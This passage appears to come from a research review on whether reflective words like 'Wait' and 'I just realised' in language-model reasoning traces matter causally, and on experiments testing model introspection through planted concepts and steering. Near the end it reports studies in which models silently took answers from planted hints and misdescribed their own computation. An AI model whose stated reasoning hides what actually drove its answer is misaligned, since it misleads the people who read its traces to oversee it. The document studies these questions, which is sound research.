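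The ban hurt three smaller Qwen3 models more. These models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. They had learned to reason by distillation, and Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on the words because they learned to reason using them. That may be right, but the model trained with reinforcement learning was more than twice as large as any of the distilled ones, so size could explain the difference.

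Banning the words does not prevent checking either. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both of the original equations. In its normal trace, which included phrases such as "let me check again", it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

### Evidence that the words matter

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells you about another. They estimated it between a model's activations at each token of its trace and its activations when it reads the correct answer. The estimate was low and steady at most tokens, but rose sharply at 0.5 to 5% of them, depending on the model. The words the model favoured at these peaks were often "So", "Hmm", "Wait" or "Let".

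They also proved a bound that links such information to errors. If $y$ is the correct answer, $H(y)$ is the initial uncertainty about it, and $h_j$ stands for the activations at step $j$, then

$$p_{\text{error}}\le\tfrac12\Big[H(y)-\sum_j I(y;h_j\mid h_{<j})\Big]$$

With four equally likely answers, $H(y)$ is 2 bits. If the activations over the whole trace carry 1.6 bits about the answer, the best possible guess from them is wrong at most 20% of the time. But the sum counts only the information each step adds to the steps before it, while the peaks measure all the information the activations at one token carry about the answer, including any already present in earlier activations. A peak at "Wait" could therefore be old information, and the bound doesn't show that the word contributed any.

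The ban is better evidence. As Qian and colleagues banned more of the words found at the peaks, accuracy in mathematics fell substantially, though not steadily. Banning the same number of randomly chosen other tokens made little difference. But many of the peak words, such as "So", "Let" and "Therefore", connect one step of an argument to the next and express no hesitation. The random tokens are also a weak comparison, because the model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens and would hardly ever have written most of them.

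A fairer comparison needs other words that the model uses equally often. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, included one. They banned about 30 words, including "Aha", "Oh", "Wait" and "I", in two models distilled from R1. These are the results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters (accuracy in percent):

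| Banned words | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 |
| Reflective words | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 |
| Other words, equally common | 64.9 | 39.4 | 20.5 | 88.4 |
| Random words | 61.5 | 39.0 | 20.1 | 88.8 |

On all four benchmarks, the model did better with the reflective words banned than with other, equally common words banned. The same was true of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, although it scored 5 points lower on AIME 2024 and 3 points lower on GSM8K than it did with no ban. These results are evidence against the idea that the reflective words are unusually important. Yu and colleagues also found that the models kept verifying and revising without them, and they regard the words as surface cues rather than reliable signs of reflection.

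The experiment's token limit favours a ban. Yu and colleagues stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens, while the larger models that Wang and colleagues tested averaged more than 12,000 on AIME 2024. Many of the AIME attempts in the experiment probably hit the limit before finishing. A ban that shortens the trace could raise accuracy just by letting more attempts finish, even if the banned words were useful.

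The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Qian and colleagues banned connecting words as well as hesitations, and mostly studied distilled models, whose performance also dropped in Wang and colleagues' tests. A large model trained with reinforcement learning seems to perform almost as well when it can't write "Wait". Kou and colleagues showed that some zero-RL models reach high accuracy while almost never writing it.

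### Adding "Wait" where the model would have stopped

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known insertion experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from a Google model to make s1-32B, the predecessor of s1.1-32B. They then used a method they call budget forcing: whenever s1-32B was about to end its reasoning, the software blocked the token that ends the trace and inserted "Wait" instead.

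In their example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry" and gets 2. After "Wait" is inserted, it rereads the question, spells out the word and gets 3.

With enough insertions of "Wait", accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gain levelled off after about six insertions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that performance rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. It also argues that most of the published rise in accuracy with reasoning length comes from cutting the model off early at the low end of the curve.

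Does the gain come from the word or from the additional computation? Muennighoff and colleagues also blocked the end of the trace twice and added a different word, or no word at all:

| Intervention | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Block the end, add nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Block the end, add "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
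| Block the end, add "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Block the end, add "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The three benchmarks contain 728 questions. With "Wait", the model got five more right overall than it did without intervention, and one more than with "Hmm", so there is no real evidence that "Wait" is better than "Hmm". When forced to continue without an added word, the model got 19 fewer right than without intervention.

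Extra room alone therefore didn't help, and the model seems to have needed some cue to reconsider. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the model may have written different amounts of text in each condition, and it may have produced mostly filler when it continued past the point where it would normally stop. A neutral word such as "Next" would have been a better control. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro's forced second attempt also lacked a neutral control.

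Qian and colleagues added computation without adding words. Whenever a model wrote one of the peak words, they passed its activations through one of its layers a second time. This raised the accuracy of R1's distilled Llama-8B model on AIME 2024 by a fifth of its original value. If the result holds, extra computation at "Wait" can help even when no words are added to the text. But Qian and colleagues would need to repeat the procedure at ordinary words to show that the position matters.

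When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the same s1 model until a trace was under a set length, accuracy was better with shorter limits. They suspect that short traces tend to be those where the model was on the right track from the start. Longer traces can thus be wrong more often, even though extending a particular trace sometimes corrects it.

### Disturbing the whole step

"Wait" usually introduces a check, so a researcher can ask whether the model uses that check. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) devised the True Thinking Score to measure this, and they have since applied it to newer models. They use "aha moment" to mean a model checking its own work, so their evidence covers revision markers and the steps that follow them, not insight expressions.

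The researchers treat each sentence as a step. They use forced answering right after the step and record the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives after its full trace. Then they change the numbers in the step by 1 to 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers, and measure again. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also changed.

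Suppose a step adds two partial results and gets 90, which is also the final answer. The probabilities below are invented.

| Earlier steps | Probability of 90, step intact | Probability of 90, step altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The first difference measures whether the model needs the step when everything else is in place. Here it hardly does, perhaps because the earlier lines already make the answer obvious. The second measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier lines are unreliable, which it clearly can. The score is the average size of the two differences:

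$$\text{TTS}=\tfrac12\big(|0.04|+|0.50|\big)=0.27$$

A decorative step has almost no effect in either case. Differences of 0.002 and 0.004, for example, give a score of 0.003, and Zhao and colleagues count anything up to 0.005 as decorative.

The study tested eleven models, with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. On MATH problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, were decorative, meaning they had little influence on the final answer. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for NVIDIA's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Very influential steps were rare. In one distilled model's AIME traces, only 6.4% of the steps scored above 0.3 for influence. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, so a lack of influence isn't limited to "Wait" and the checks that follow it.

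Checks can be decorative, though. In one problem, a model calculates the side of an octagon as $10\sqrt2-10\approx4.142$ and rounds it to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", repeats the calculation with more decimal places of $\sqrt2$, and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005.

Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces largely preserved its accuracy when it answered from what was left. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This is partly what one would expect from any such score, because later steps tend to score higher and some of them probably state the answer. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces without the lowest-scoring half. It kept its accuracy of 88% on MATH problems while its average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488. (The abstract gives a reduction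 of 66%, but these figures make it a third.)

A model may also write a correct check that doesn't affect its final answer. Zhao and colleagues altered the steps before a decorative check so that they pointed to a wrong answer, and kept the cases where the model gave a wrong answer despite the correct check. They computed a steering direction from the difference between average activations at high-scoring steps and at steps that scored zero. Adding this direction to the tokens of the check led the model to the right answer in up to 51% of these cases.

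They also steered models towards using altered steps that the models had previously disregarded. This changed the answer of R1's distilled Qwen-7B model from right to wrong in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for steering in a random direction. The effect was much weaker in the distilled Llama-8B model, at 17.6% compared with 3.5%. These figures are for whichever layer worked best, so they somewhat overstate the effect. Still, they suggest that whether a sentence affects the answer depends on the model's internal state, which a reader of the trace can't see.

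### Why a low score doesn't make a step useless

One weakness of the True Thinking Score that matters for "Wait" is that altering a step can make it visibly absurd. In one printed example, the alteration adds a stray factor of 4 and a negative exponent to a correct trigonometric check. If the model ignores the altered step, it may have detected the error, so the result doesn't prove that it would also have ignored the original.

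More importantly, the model has to answer immediately after the step. "Wait, let me try another method" doesn't contain an answer, and the model hasn't tried the other method yet. If its probability of answering correctly is 0.02 with or without the sentence, the sentence scores zero, even if it would have led to the right answer twenty lines later.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by letting the model finish. They went through traces from R1's distilled Qwen-14B model one sentence at a time, generating 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 from just before it. They discarded the continuations that began with a sentence of similar meaning and compared the answers in the rest:

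$$\text{importance}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer without the sentence})\,\|\,p(\text{answer with it})\,\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two distributions are identical. If there are only two possible answers and the right one comes up 30% of the time without the sentence and 80% with it, the sentence's importance is about 0.58.

By this measure, sentences that set out a plan, express uncertainty or backtrack mattered more than calculations. When the researchers used forced answering instead, calculations ranked highest. The model gets a number to report only from the calculation, though a plan can determine which calculation it does.

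One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The expected accuracy declines up to sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck, and rises sharply at sentence 13, where it sets out to convert the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal the rise, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

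In this trace, a specific new method contributed more to the answer than the decision to look again. But the decision also affected later sentences. When the researchers blocked later sentences from drawing on sentence 12, the sentences that changed most included the one that points out the conflict between 20 and 19 and the one that explains it.

The main analysis covers one model and 20 traces from ten problems. The researchers chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence has the most room to change the outcome. They also replaced whole sentences, so the results don't separate the effect of the word "Wait" from that of the doubt or the new idea that comes with it.

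### How a replaceable word can still have an effect

Suppose that a model has just made a slip. If it writes "Wait", it ends up right 60% of the time, and if it carries on, 30% of the time. At that point, the word makes a difference of 30 percentage points. Now suppose that a ban prevents the model from writing "Wait", and that it instead writes "Substituting this back gives" in 90% of the cases where it would have written the word. If that works equally well, and the model carries on in the remaining 10%, it ends up right

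$$0.9\times60\%+0.1\times30\%=57\%$$

of the time. The ban costs only 3 points, although the word had a large effect whenever it appeared. (The numbers are invented.)

Models do substitute similar wording for banned words. When Qian and colleagues banned "Wait", a model sometimes wrote "But wait", in which the lower-case word is a different token. Replacing a sentence only once can likewise understate its importance, because the model may express the same thought a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly in *Thought Branches* to measure how resilient a sentence is.

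A ban can also have little effect on average because it removes helpful and useless "waits" together. Hwang and colleagues distinguish "rethink" waits, which come before the largest jump in the probability of the correct answer, from "recall" waits, which come after it and mostly introduce another check. Removing a recall wait saves tokens and may stop the model from abandoning a right answer, but removing a rethink wait may keep it from finding one. These effects could largely cancel out in a benchmark score, even if individual answers depend on the word.

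*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that inserting a single "wait" into a trace from R1's smallest distilled model made the word up to 100 times as probable at later positions. Yet penalising "wait", "hmm" and similar words in the same model barely reduced its accuracy and shortened its answers by about 1,000 tokens each. An inserted "wait" can therefore change much of the text that follows even when the word isn't needed to solve the problem.

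None of these experiments banned or inserted an insight expression by itself. A researcher could take traces in which a model wrote "Now I see it", replace the phrase with "Next", and generate a hundred continuations from each version. If the same idea followed equally often in both versions, the phrase would have made no difference at that point, even if the answer depended entirely on the idea.

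## Can a model observe its own states when it says "I realise"?

"Now I see it", "I just realised we can factor this" and "I notice something odd in how I'm processing this" are about the model itself, and they can be true or false even if the answer doesn't depend on them. "I just realised", for example, means that the model lacked an idea a moment ago and has it now.

The phrase "I just realised" is an introspective report only if the change it describes caused it. A model that writes the phrase before every key step, because people do, will often be right by luck. Researchers have tested this kind of causal link mainly with planted concepts such as "bread" or "ocean". Their results are therefore evidence about self-report in general, and hardly any concern insight expressions or revision markers.

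According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some philosophers and psychologists think human introspection is closely related to consciousness, while others call it an elaborate illusion. The experiments on language models test for cause and effect and do not address consciousness.

### A lenient definition and a strict one

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lenient definition. A model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. For example, a model that writes a paragraph at a high sampling temperature can read its own erratic prose and correctly infer that the temperature was high. This report meets the definition because it is accurate and the temperature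 caused it by affecting the prose.

This definition is useful because researchers can test it without first settling what consciousness is. It may also be fair by human standards, since on one philosophical view people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they use on others. For example, someone who takes a third helping and concludes that they must have been hungry has still learnt something about themselves.

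Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could read the wild prose and reach the same conclusion. They require privileged access, meaning that the model must get information about its own states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which a person can normally feel without observing their own behaviour. When Song and colleagues had models judge the temperature behind a text, the models did no better than chance, and no better on their own text than on another model's.

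Temperature is hard for a model to detect, though, because the software applies it after the model's last layer. The activations therefore don't contain the setting, and a model could judge it better than an outside observer only by comparing the words in the text with its own predictions. Failure at this task is weak evidence about whether a model can observe states that its activations do contain, such as an expected answer.

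The strict definition is the useful one for someone reading a trace. If another model could infer equally well from the text that the first model had just become able to solve the problem, "I just realised" would give the reader no new information.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) also finds the strict definition more compelling and gives four conditions for introspective awareness.

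1. Accuracy: the description is correct.
2. Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is correct, but it may just be repeating its training.
3. Internality: the state influences the description inside the model and not through text the model has already written. A model that notices its obsession with a topic by rereading its own sentences doesn't qualify.
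4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state before or while it reports it. Suppose that researchers stimulate the concept of love while a model answers a question about its thoughts. It may begin with "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and then write "love" only because the stimulation makes that word likely.

Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition.

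### Planting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the experiments in 2025 on nine Claude models. He got a direction for "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then added that direction to the model's activations at one layer while it answered a different question.

Researchers use ordinary steering but ask the model a new question. In the prompt, they explain that they can inject "thoughts" into its activations and ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.

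The yes-or-no answer matters because a push towards "bread" explains why a model mentions bread, but not why it reports detecting something. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning it. A model that wrote "bread" first could have noticed that the word was out of place and inferred that it had been pushed towards it.

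Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey planted a concept at the best strength and in the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. In one example, he planted a direction taken from text in capital letters, and the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. In 100 trials without a planted concept, none of the nine production models reported detecting one.

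The controls rule out some simpler explanations:

- The planted directions might make the model say yes to anything. They didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.
- The model might say yes because that gives it an opening to talk about bread. Lindsey therefore offered another opening, inviting it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.
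- Any disturbance might do. Random directions had to be much stronger than concept directions to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 out of 100.

Most trials still failed. In one, Lindsey planted the concept "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything before adding that the ocean remained calm. The model also did much worse without an explanation of the set-up. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without a planted concept and 42% of the time with one, but only 2 of the 50 replies with a planted concept suggested it had noticed the concept itself. This gives reason to doubt that "I just realised" reports an internal state, because a model writes the phrase when nobody has told it what to look for.

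Even a false-alarm rate close to zero may not be low enough. Suppose that a model is in some reportable state at one point in every hundred, reports it 20% of the time, and falsely reports it at 1% of the other points. The odds that a given report is true are then

$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.20}{0.01}\approx 0.20$$

or a probability of about 17%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probability would be 67%. A hundred clean control trials can't tell these two cases apart, because they are compatible with any false-alarm rate up to about 3%.

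One of Lindsey's examples contains a revision marker with a known internal cause. He planted the concept "amphitheaters" in a late layer. The model first denied detecting a thought, then compared its mental state to "my typical amphitheaters", wrote "wait, that's odd", and reported an injected thought about amphitheatres. The planted concept caused the "wait", but probably through the stray word in the text, which any reader would have noticed, so the report fails the internality condition.

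### Checking an earlier intention

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to everyday use because the prompts don't mention planted thoughts. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and filled in the model's reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident.

He then repeated the exchange but planted "bread" in the activations at the earlier sentence, before the forced reply. The model now often accepted the word as its own. Planting a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did planting "bread" after the reply. So the model's answer depended partly on something in its earlier activations that works like a record of what it had been about to output, and not only on how well the word suited the sentence.

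An honest "I just realised" would need a similar comparison between an earlier state and the present one. But the planted concept led the model to accept "bread" as intentional, and the model also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

### Detecting a thought without knowing which

Researchers outside Anthropic can't plant concepts in Claude, so they have repeated the experiment on models with published weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two of the largest such models:

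| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected a thought, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The wrong guesses were generally concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever concept Lederman and Mahowald had planted. If the models had partly recognised it, we would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean".

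Two further experiments distinguished detecting a planted thought from naming it. When the steering that planted the thought stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected about as many thoughts as before but mentioned the right concept much less often. In some settings, wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into the reply, compared with about 43 for right ones. The model apparently detects that something is unusual, and continued steering sometimes pushes the right word into its reply later.

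Lederman and Mahowald's other controls gave results less favourable to the models. At many layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injected thought as often as it claimed that it had received one itself. Even in one of the better settings, in 29% of trials it reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its rate of detecting injected thoughts at the same layers, so they conclude that some of the detection is real.

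In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs that models also detect the content. They planted concepts in the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model almost always denied noticing anything, although the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI works, detections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

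The information shared between nine planted concepts and the model's guesses also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give about 3.17 bits if the nine were equally common, so the model recovered up to a third of the available information. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering makes a concept more probable anyway, and that the method can't distinguish this effect from recognition.

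The extra information in the prompt didn't have to be true to have this effect. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, by the same team, reports similar shifts towards "yes" from vague or mechanically wrong explanations, and from poetic talk of resonance and echoes. The prompt seems to work by making the model more likely to report a signal it already has, rather than by improving its understanding of introspection.

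### Where the ability comes from

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the stage of training that creates the ability to detect a thought. The base version of Google's Gemma3-27B claimed to detect one in 42% of trials where there was none and in 40 to 42% of trials where there was one, so its claims did not indicate whether a thought was present. The final chat version never claimed to detect a thought when there was none.

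They then tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each training stage. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model still couldn't tell whether a thought had been planted. The ability first appeared after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. When the researchers repeated this stage themselves, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. After training on shuffled pairs, the difference was 0.6 points.

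DeepSeek-V3-Base could write "Aha! I can use this" before its later training, while the base models of Gemma and OLMo couldn't detect a planted thought at all. The comparison is loose because the models are different and planted thoughts aren't realisations. But it suggests that models learn to write phrases that express discovery well before they can report on their own activations. R1-Zero never had this kind of preference training.

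The researchers traced Gemma's detection of planted concepts to two groups of features. The first group, in the layers just after the point where the concept is planted, responds to disturbances in many directions. It suppresses a second group in later layers, which otherwise makes the model answer "No". Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

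Models' trained habit of denying inner states hides some of their ability to detect them. When Macar, Yang and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial that it noticed anything is therefore also weak evidence.

How a model presents itself also matters. Gemma kept some ability to detect planted thoughts when the researchers swapped or removed the usual user and assistant roles. When they asked it to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state, it described internal states whether or not they had planted anything. The role-play account would predict this for a story, but it less easily explains the reports that did depend on a planted concept.

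### Reacting to something unusual

A mechanism that responds to any unusual state would pass Lindsey's test. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that all his trials were either normal or steered, so "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials.

Singh and colleagues added trials in which they altered only the text, with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but they often labelled these text-only trials as injected thoughts. When the researchers added a third answer option for manipulation through the text, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nobody had intervened.

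On its own, the two-option result is fairly weak evidence against introspection. An instruction to be obsessed with apples probably does put a model in an unusual state, and a model that can choose only between "injected thought" and "nothing" has no fully correct answer. The failure with three options is stronger evidence. But a person can report dizziness accurately without knowing whether an illness or a drug caused it, and Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor a state without knowing its source. Their result refutes the claim that these models detect interventions specifically, but the models may still notice an unusual state.

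Singh and colleagues also doubt that noticing an internal change is enough for introspection. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports would often be right, and its internal state would cause them, yet nobody would say that it observes itself. They compare real introspection to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. An accurate report could come from either kind of process, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is introspecting.

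Their other experiment shows a problem with testing a model's reports against a probe. In earlier work by Ji-An and colleagues, a model learned to predict labels that the researchers had computed from its activations as it read sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input words alone, before any layer had processed them, and it matched or beat the model. Predicting the labels therefore did not require access to the model's activations. A probe that finds a belief shift near "I just realised" is similarly weak evidence that the model observed its own state if the shift is already obvious from the trace.

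Researchers also disagree about the simplest alternative explanation, a general bias towards "yes". The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* reports that planting concepts in open models made "yes" a more likely answer even to questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Lindsey found no such effect in Opus 4.1, and Lederman and Mahowald found little of it in their models. The bias evidently depends on the model and the steering strength, so every replication needs its own control.

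Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran several of these set-ups on a wide range of models. He calls the evidence "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. He argues that, since open models show similar effects, companies that believe their models are different now have to demonstrate it.

### Wrong explanations from models and people

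A model can give a correct answer and then misdescribe how it reached it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

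The explanation works as a justification, because the schoolbook method does show that the answer is 95, but it fails the accuracy condition as a report of the model's own process. This is probably because human text contains many explanations of carrying the 1 and none of how Claude adds. Descriptions of sudden realisation are also common in human text.

But "I just realised" is a weaker claim than an account of a method, because it means only that something changed. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, models were better at detecting a disturbance than at identifying it, so a model might correctly report that it has just had an idea but be wrong about where the idea came from.

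People make the same mistake. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling more than we can know*, discuss Norman Maier's experiment on insight. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier set a cord swinging, as if by accident, and many of them found the solution within a minute. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord when he asked how they had solved the problem. One typical answer was "It just dawned on me".

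Those people had just found the solution and were wrong only about what had led them to it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of what would cause it, much as an observer would. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to the models they studied, which detect a real anomaly and then guess what it was.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to a machine version of Maier's. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and picked out the cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of its reasoning traces on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

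Leaving out an influence is different from making a false claim, and both models date from early 2025. Still, a trace in which the model takes its answer from a hint and then writes "Now I see it" would look exactly like one in which it works the answer out. The crossword trace was a similar case, since the model copied its solution, INSOLE, from the prompt.

### Applying the conditions to "Now I see it"

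Suppose a model has been stuck on a problem for thirty lines, writes "Now I see it", and then states the key idea. Each of Lindsey's conditions requires different evidence.

| Condition | What researchers would have to find | How the phrase could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Continuations sampled just before the phrase rarely reach the idea without a further search, and those sampled a few lines earlier almost never do | The model had the idea all along, or hasn't got it yet |
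| Grounding | Without the change in the activations, the model doesn't write the phrase | The phrase follows thirty lines of failure, whatever the activations contain |
| Internality | The change isn't apparent from the trace so far | The last line has already ruled out every other option |
| Metacognitive representation | The activations represent having just found something, as well as the idea itself | The phrase is simply a likely opening for a key step |

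The accuracy test also needs continuations that start just after the phrase, and most of these should go straight to the same idea. But the phrase itself might have caused the idea. The report is true only if the change it describes happens no later than the computation that produces the phrase's first word.

Internality is especially hard to show in a reasoning trace, because a model rereads everything it has written and most of its ideas probably depend on that text. A person can also have an insight while looking at their own notes, so this dependence doesn't rule out internality. But researchers would need to show that the model's report contains information about the change that a careful reader couldn't get from the trace. They could give the same trace to a second model, have it predict where "Now I see it" should come, and check whether the original model places the phrase more accurately.

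### A test that could settle one case

The cleanest test is to create the internal change deliberately and see whether the model then says "I realise". R1-Zero's equation, $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, would suit this well because its solution has a specific key idea, solving for $a$ instead of $x$.

A researcher would first compute a direction for this idea from activations recorded on other equations before the model writes the idea down, leaving out any passage that contains an insight expression. The researcher would then take traces in which the model is stuck, add the direction to the activations halfway through, and generate a hundred continuations from each. An insight expression should count only if it comes before the idea appears in the text.

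The three main explanations predict different results:

| What the researcher plants in a stuck trace | The phrase reports a new idea | The phrase follows cues in the text | The phrase follows any disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rare | Same rate in every row | Rare |
| The key idea, halfway through | Common | Same rate in every row | Common |
| An unrelated idea, halfway through | Rare | Same rate in every row | Common |
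| The key idea, from the first line | Rare halfway through | Same rate in every row | Common throughout |

The last row matters because "I just realised" describes a change. If the idea was present from the start, the phrase is false when it appears halfway through, even if the idea is useful.

Blocking, a form of amnesic probing, does the reverse. The researcher removes the idea's direction from the activations just before the model would write "Now I see it". If this eliminates the phrase, but removing an unrelated direction of the same size does not, the idea was part of the phrase's cause. If the model still announces a discovery but does not go on to state one, the phrase depended on something else.

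Positive results in both directions would establish grounding for that idea in that model. They would not settle the fourth condition, because a model could have learned from human text that "aha" tends to come before a key step, and could write it whenever such a step is ready. A comment on the forum post *skepticism about introspection in llms* describes a method that could help. The commenter plants a concept in one of five sentences and asks the model which one, so a habit of saying yes can't produce the right answer. A researcher could similarly plant the key idea at different lines and ask the model at which line it realised what to do. The text would have to be the same in every version, so that the model couldn't find the answer by rereading it.

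Researchers have already run parts of this test. Lindsey planted concepts in a model and got it to report them, but he had told it to expect them, and they weren't solutions to a problem it was working on. Cheng and colleagues used the same design to study revision markers by steering a model's confidence. Neither experiment planted a solution and counted how often "Now I see it" followed.
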